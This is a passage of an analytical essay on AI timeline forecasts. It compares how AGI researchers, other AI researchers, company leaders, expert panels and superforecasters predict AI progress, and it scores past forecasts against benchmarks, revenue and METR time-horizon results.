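The largest gap comes from public statements. In 2015 AI Impacts took predictions of human-level AI made since 2000 and sorted them by the forecaster's field. The median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, and about 85% of AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. But the data included only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else, so 85% of AGI researchers is about 11 people. One person did the sorting quickly, using general knowledge and some web searches, and probably already knew some of the predicted dates. Moving two or three people between groups this small could shift a median by years.

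Armstrong and Sotala had analysed the same collection three years earlier and found hardly any difference between experts and non-experts. The 95 dated predictions they analysed went back to the 1950s, with 62 from experts and 33 from people such as journalists, writers and amateurs. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the others'.

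These two results can both be right. Armstrong and Sotala counted AGI researchers, other AI researchers and software developers all as experts, so later dates from the other two groups could have masked early dates from the AGI researchers. In a survey that the AI researcher Toby Walsh published in 2018, specialists in AI and robotics even gave later dates than non-experts.

Whether forecasters choose to publish their predictions may matter as much as their field. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 63 experts in or around AI. One expected AI at the level of a human adult in 10 years, 16 expected it in 20 years, 20 in 50 years, and 26 in more than 50. The forum post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares these answers with the published predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, and the polled experts gave clearly later dates. AI Impacts also noticed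 that people who choose to make public predictions expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. Some of the 18-year gap might therefore be due to which AGI researchers chose to make public predictions.

The wording of a question can also move dates by as much as the gap between the groups. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked half the respondents how likely it was to exist by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The date by which it had a 50% chance of existing was 34 years away in the first version and 17 years away in the second. The people in AI Impacts' analysis had not answered a common question, so they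 may also have meant different things by human-level AI.

Forecasts also differ by where researchers studied, which has no obvious link with closeness to the work. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

### Three explanations for one gap

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 analysis, offered three explanations for the gap between the dates given by AGI researchers and those given by other AI researchers: the planning fallacy, better information, and optimists being more likely to enter the field. Each explanation implies a different spread of dates.

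Suppose five AI researchers expect AGI in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 years, so their median is 30 years. The table shows what AGI researchers might forecast under each explanation.

| Explanation | How the dates change | AGI researchers' forecasts, in years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Every time shrinks by half | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 | 15 |
| Better information | Insiders agree on a date that others don't yet expect | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 15 |
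| Selection | Only people who expect AGI within 20 years join | 10, 20 | 15 |

The medians are the same, so only the spread can distinguish the explanations. The planning fallacy produces one forecast, 5 years, that is earlier than any from the other AI researchers. Better information brings the dates close together, while selection leaves only dates that some other AI researchers also give. Real forecasts are much noisier than these examples. Grace expected all three explanations to produce similar-looking curves, and each roughly fitted the data. More than one explanation could also be true.

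How to correct AGI researchers' forecasts depends on why their dates are earlier. If the planning fallacy is responsible, a reader should double the time they predict. If the researchers have better information, their dates should stay as they are and everyone else's should move earlier. If people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to enter the field, multiplying the researchers' times by a fixed factor would not correct for this, and it would be better to also ask well-informed people outside the field.

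Following the same people over time would be a better test. If the planning fallacy explains the early dates, researchers' dates should move earlier once they start trying to build AGI themselves. If selection explains them, the researchers' dates should already have been early before they started that work. Separate public statements can't show which of these happened.

The 2023 survey offers some evidence against the planning fallacy, at least for AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that pace, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, whereas respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 24 years. If they had imagined an unrealistically smooth path, their direct forecasts should have been earlier than their past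 progress implied, but they were later. The comparison is imperfect because high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including those in the slowest areas. Still, the result is very different from that of Robin Hanson's informal conversations, in which past progress implied a wait of centuries.

If insiders give earlier dates because they have better information, other people's dates should move towards theirs as that information spreads, and they have. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. By October 2023, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But the same shift would happen if AI advanced faster than anyone had good reason to expect, and insiders who were simply optimistic by temperament would then look well informed.

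### How selection produces a gap without any difference in knowledge

Selection is the hardest of the three explanations to see, because it can make a group's forecasts too early without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 students know the same facts about AI, and those facts point to AGI in 40 years. Because the students differ in temperament, 200 of them expect it in 20 years, 200 in 30, 200 in 40, 200 in 50 and 200 in 60. Their average forecast is 40 years, so the students as a whole are unbiased. If only those who expect AGI within 30 years think it worth a career, the 400 who enter the field will have an average forecast of 25 years, 15 years earlier than the facts suggest.

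Average of the 400 who join = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 years

Average of the 600 who don't = (40 + 50 + 60) / 3 = 50 years

If AGI arrives in 40 years, the researchers' average forecast will have been 15 years too early and everyone else's 10 years too late. The researchers didn't underestimate how long their own work would take, exaggerate, or learn anything special after joining the field.

The smaller group has the larger bias. If only the 200 students who expect AGI within 20 years join, they are 20 years early, while the other 800 are on average five years late. AI Impacts used similar reasoning to argue that selection probably accounts for at most the whole gap between the groups, about two decades, and that most of the error would be in the AGI researchers' forecasts, because they are by far the smaller group.

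A little variation in temperament is enough to produce a gap that large. Suppose people's dates follow a bell curve and the most optimistic tenth go into AGI research. The researchers' median is then the 5th percentile of the whole population, which is 1.64 standard deviations before the population's median. Everyone else's median is the 55th percentile, 0.13 standard deviations after it. The gap is about 1.77 standard deviations, so if equally informed people's dates had a standard deviation of ten years, selection alone would produce a gap of about 18 years. Expert forecasts seem to vary by more than a ten-year standard deviation, since Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

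Selection must be weaker in reality than in this model, where every AGI researcher gives an earlier date than everyone else. In the real data, about two of the 13 AGI researchers were no more optimistic than the median AI researcher. People also choose a field because it pays well or has interesting problems, and the less their choice depends on when they expect AGI, the smaller the gap will be. Experience could reduce the gap further. If the 400 researchers in the example learned enough to halve their errors, their average forecast would rise from 25 to 32.5 years.

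Selection doesn't affect an average that includes everyone in proportion. In the example, combining the 400 researchers with the other 600 people gives 40 years again. But AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, almost as many as all other AI researchers, a much larger group. AI Impacts also found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. It concluded that combined predictions were probably too early, by something like decades. That conclusion depends on the gap between the groups being mostly bias. If AGI researchers had better information, giving them more weight would make the average more accurate.

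### Sincere optimism and strategic misstatement

People may also give dates that they don't believe. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large construction projects run late and over budget, distinguishes sincere optimism from strategic misstatement. In strategic misstatement, someone knowingly gives an unrealistic date because an honest one might lose them the contract or the funding.

Sincere optimists and people who exaggerate should give different dates in private. Suppose the head of an AI company tells investors to expect AGI in 2029. A sincere optimist would also write 2029 in an anonymous survey or bet on it, while someone who was exaggerating might write 2035. Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone found no bias in anonymous predictions, which suggests that some people do adjust their dates for an audience.

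OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "coming into view". *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many in the field regarded such claims as marketing spin. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that company leaders did so, and their critics may have incentives too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said at Davos in January 2026 that training on text alone would never lead to human-level intelligence. His new company is developing a different kind of AI that learns from video (Fortune, 2026), so he also has a commercial reason to say this, though he may well believe it.

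Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about forecasters' motives. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that experts prefer dates about 15 to 25 years away, which are close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their careers. Experts did favour such dates, but so did non-experts, most of whom had no research career to protect. A shared habit of treating "about twenty years" as a natural answer would explain both groups' predictions better than a motive that only experts have.

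### What company leaders have predicted

Company leaders give the earliest dates of any prominent group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the heads of leading AI companies as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

The dates of a few such forecasts have now passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives these verdicts as of September 2026.

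| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years | Still open |

All three forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. But the ledger is a small website with no named author, and it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Whether Altman's forecast was too early also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. More importantly, a list of hits and misses treats a forecast that came true three months late the same as one that was wrong by thirty years.

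According to Todd, over a recent 18-month period, a reader would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. The leaders' times therefore needed multiplying by one to three. The thesis students' times needed multiplying by about 1.6, so the planning fallacy could produce errors of this size. It is also more likely to affect company leaders than most forecasters, because leaders' predictions about the whole field are partly predictions about their own company's next product.

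Leaders have less reason to exaggerate about the next six months than about AGI, because everyone will soon find out whether they were right. Their short forecasts could therefore be nearly right even if their longer ones were mostly salesmanship. The longer ones are also hard to check. Hassabis told TIME that AGI could be five to ten years away, an estimate that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites, and he gave the same range at Davos in January 2026. If a forecaster repeats a range each year, its end moves a year later each time, and the forecast may never be tested.

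Researchers answering surveys, which don't attach names to individual answers, give much later dates than the leaders do. In the 2023 survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The two groups are different people and were often talking about different things, so the gap of about two decades doesn't measure how much the leaders exaggerate. Definitions matter even among the researchers, whose date for a 50% chance was 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every occupation instead of every task. A fair test of exaggeration would compare what the leaders say in public with what they say anonymously.

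### The panel's dates in spring 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to a direct comparison, because people at different distances from AI development answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The institute sought out experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel relies less than a collection of public statements does on people who volunteer their opinions.

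In the first three rounds of questions, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, and few of these were statistically significant. If closeness to the work reliably led to earlier dates, the computer scientists and industry staff should have expected faster progress than the economists. But "industry" is a broad category and could hide a difference between people building the most advanced models and everyone else. Selection may also have weakened since 2015, as AI companies have grown and people have had more reasons to join them besides expecting AGI soon.

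The panel gave dates for AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it did. AGI meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

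- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of performance and no limit on cost, so it could lead to a different date.

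| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if so | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

The median year applies only to futures in which the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Combining the experts' median answers gives a rough overall probability:

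Chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between those years, in about 2057 if it rises steadily. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not would make their forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

The superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, although in 2025 they had expected slightly less progress on most questions. The three-year difference over AGI is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty, since they gave a 25% chance of AGI arriving by 2039 and a 25% chance of it arriving after 2065. Members of the public expected AI to manage the eight-hour tasks in 2037, seven years after the experts' date. On this panel, people with no special knowledge gave the latest dates, as the information explanation would predict, but specialising in AI added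 little to what a good generalist could work out.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026. The panel answered before then, and its members may have changed their dates since.

### A dispute over what the panel was asked

The AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, as well as what AI will be able to do. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. In its first round, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

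A forum writer called titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that a share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose someone expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. If that person thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, they should expect this share of the panel to choose it:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

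If the same person had answered 23%, that would mean they gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned this way. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as though the question asked for the probability of rapid progress, so the average probably mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the report's wording but defended the question. In 2030 it can count how many panelists choose each scenario and score everyone's forecasts, even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, who coauthored the report, also argued that the error had no large effect on the main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The experts' longer dates don't depend on this question.

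The 2026 question avoids the worst of the problem by asking for a probability, but panelists still had to predict their colleagues' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the others will take five years to agree that it has arrived should answer 2045, so the panel's dates could be later than its members' own expectations.

The next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It covered risks and produced no new date for AGI. Experts and superforecasters again gave similar answers. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The following round covered benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth.

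## What scored forecasts of AI show about closeness to the work

AI researchers have forecast achievements narrower than AGI, such as winning at poker or reaching a certain score on a test. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can be scored, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. In a few cases, people further from the work answered the same questions.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

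In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. She asked how many years it would take before AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the answers six and a half years later. By Levermore's count, the researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 of the milestones by then, and it had reached 10. Some judgements were close calls, and Levermore thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

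Levermore published two versions of the analysis on the same day, and neither is marked as final. The researchers' Brier score is 0.19 in one and 0.21 in the other. The version with the higher score includes a table of all 32 milestones, and calculating the score from that table gives 0.21.

The survey asked when a leading laboratory would be able to achieve each milestone within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed a year for the work and scored the probabilities for the first five and a half years. For each milestone, Levermore used the highest probability the researchers had given for a date within that period, or 10% if all their dates were later. For example, the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of transcribing speech as well as humans within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, so Levermore scored this as a 10% forecast.

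| Probability counted | Milestones reached | Milestones not reached | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 18 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 6.80, and 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21.

Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored if they had multiplied or divided the time they gave each milestone by 1.5. Both changes make the score worse. The two versions give different figures for the worse scores, between 0.26 and 0.29, while applying the stated rule to the table gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. Either way, stretching these forecasts by the thesis students' factor of about 1.6 would have made them less accurate.

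The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than at predicting which ones. They scored 0.21, the same as someone who knew the total in advance and gave every milestone a 31% chance. They had some idea of which would come first, since half of the eight milestones counted at 50% or more had happened, compared with a quarter of the others. Rounding the probabilities down also made their score slightly worse. In Levermore's view, text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

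### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, the blogger Scott Alexander was at first amazed by AI researchers' 2016 forecasts. Their median date for an AI that could write a good high school history essay was 2023, and Alexander judged that this was exactly when it happened. He counted six milestones that the researchers had predicted too early and six too late. The dates in his table suggest that they predicted eight too early, three of them by a year or less, so the forecasts may have leaned slightly early.

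But Grace had asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and those answers look much worse. About 740 researchers replied, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. By June 2023 nine milestones had happened, all before the new median dates, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. A few had happened before the survey went out. For example, an AI program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers in 2022 expected this in 2027.

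Some of the imbalance comes from when Alexander was writing. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so by June 2023 a forecast could have proved too late but not too early. A list of failed predictions of human-level AI has the opposite flaw, because it can only include predictions that were too early.

The errors were large even allowing for the timing. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between 4 and 10 years. Alexander also found only a weak correlation, of about 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. In both surveys, the game Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected AI to master soonest, and Alexander judged that AI still hadn't mastered it.

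Alexander suggests that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, say six for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, and give the same number whenever they are asked. The typical median date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart, so the suggestion could be about half right. The Japanese forecasts about cancer followed a similar pattern. If researchers answer this way, the 2016 group may have been accurate partly because its conventional answers happened to match the pace of AI in those years.

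By the end of 2026, the median 2016 dates for 28 of the 32 milestones will have passed. For one of the remaining four, the forecasts appear to have been much too late. In 2016 the researchers gave 2066 as the median date for a machine that could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and in 2022 they gave 2037. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, so it may not be complete, but the proofs came about forty years before the date given in 2016 and eleven years before the one given in 2022.

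Forecasts made closer to the event were not much more accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had forecast unusually fast progress, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

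### Experts and generalists in one tournament

These surveys questioned only researchers, so they can't show whether outsiders would have done better. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in a subject such as AI or climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. For the four AI questions, the table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. For the two climate questions, it shows each group's median forecast for 2024.

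| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | Happened |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | Happened |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | Happened |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
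| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On average, the experts gave the AI results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

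In both fields the specialists expected more progress than the generalists did, as Tichy's most knowledgeable respondents had. This made the AI specialists more accurate than the generalists, because AI moved fast, but it made the climate specialists less accurate, because hydrogen and carbon capture didn't. If the AI specialists did better because they had better information, the climate specialists' information ought to have helped them too. A general tendency to expect more progress in one's own field would explain both results. The AI specialists may still have known something useful, but the four questions can't show it, because they all came out the same way and anyone who gave higher probabilities was bound to score better.

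A lean of this kind should roughly cancel out over a mixed set of questions, and it did. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Knowledge and practice did help, since a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue.

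The tournament also can't be used to choose whose AGI date to believe, because accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to forecasters' views about long-term risks. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since seen a similar pattern on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a round of questions from late 2025, reports that when the two groups disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress. The experts were still too cautious about a test of hard programming problems. Their median forecast was that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%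 soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had forecast, although the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved 5, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of the year, and 421 did. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the answers. AI Digest had recruited mostly through social media and its own newsletter, which attracted people who expected AI to advance quickly. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The respondents were closer to the work than the public, but they weren't the field's senior scientists.

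| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

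The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low for Cybench, and about 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, so they had no consistent bias in either direction. Respondents who gave 80% ranges were also well calibrated on the tests, with between 70% and 87% of their ranges containing the result.

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement tended to forecast too little progress, and those who answered after tended to forecast too much. Still, the respondents forecast FrontierMath scores far better than some later forecasters who had more information. Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel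 expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old figure for OpenAI. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting point gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to 4.8 times its starting level, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result.

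Respondents erred in the other direction about public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI every day may easily overestimate how much others think about it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give much help to people without expert training in biology. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time.

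Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower at forecasting the tests than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can believe that test scores will rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that high scores mean much. A forecaster's record on tests is therefore weak evidence of how well they can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

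### What the time horizon measures

Most tests stop being useful once AI systems score close to 100%. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, so many forecasters use it to track progress. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

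chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *b* is 1. It will complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. It will complete 48-hour tasks 20% of the time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals. AI usually takes much less time, since it is several times faster than people on most tasks it can do. The system may also not be able to replace someone for a day and a half, because the professionals were new to each task and someone who knew the project well would have been quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and much real work has neither.

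Long horizons are hard to measure because METR has had few long tasks. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection. Errors in the human times may also inflate the leading systems' 50% horizons. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this could lower them by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

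In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the easier stretch could predict later gains too early.

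### Forecasts of the time horizon for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. According to the institute, the record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that the experts expected over eight months. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he still thought that was on track.

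METR's staff are about as close to this measure as anyone can be. A forum user called Nikola polled 10 to 12 of them, apparently in late 2025, about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would be above 16 hours and a 29% chance of it being above 32, which suggests a median a little over 20 hours. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure by then.

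One reader objected that 20 hours was far above the trend, putting the latest result at 2 hours and 42 minutes. From there, the horizon would reach about 9 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, as it had over the long run, or nearly 22 hours if it doubled every four months, as it had for part of the recent past. The staff had apparently assumed the faster rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of roughly 15 to 40. It looked too low within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for January's record holder. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the exact number literally.

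*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, measures AI systems on much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, it exceeds the 32 hours that METR's staff had given a 29% chance and is at the top of Cotra's range.

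The staff therefore probably forecast progress too late, though they expected more of it than the forum's trend-watchers thought reasonable. They also seem to have expected more than the panel did, despite answering several months earlier. If *b* is 1, as in the example above, the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 14 hours at 50%. The comparison is rough because *b* differs between AI systems and the staff poll was tiny.

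The 32-hour question isn't firmly settled either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a horizon of 40 hours, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours. So the horizon has almost certainly passed 16 hours, may or may not have passed 32, and has clearly been doubling more often than once every seven months.

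### Tests, revenue and real work

Whether a forecast of AI turned out early or late has depended heavily on its subject. The clearest example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, co-written by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes about a year and a half. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

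That average covers errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that OpenAI would reach $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

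Other groups also underestimated revenue, just as most forecasters underestimated the growth of wind power. The superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd says they passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Revenue depends on prices, customers and competitors as well as on what the systems can do.

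Forecasts about the use of AI at work are harder to score, because the result depends on what counts as use. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. That forecast was too low, though assisting with a task is a much lower standard than doing it alone.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared predictions about long tasks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Extrapolations of METR's measure gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, a system that could finish 33-hour test tasks 80% of the time would match that success rate only on one-hour tasks inside OpenAI. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. Naam also found that the gap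 was growing.

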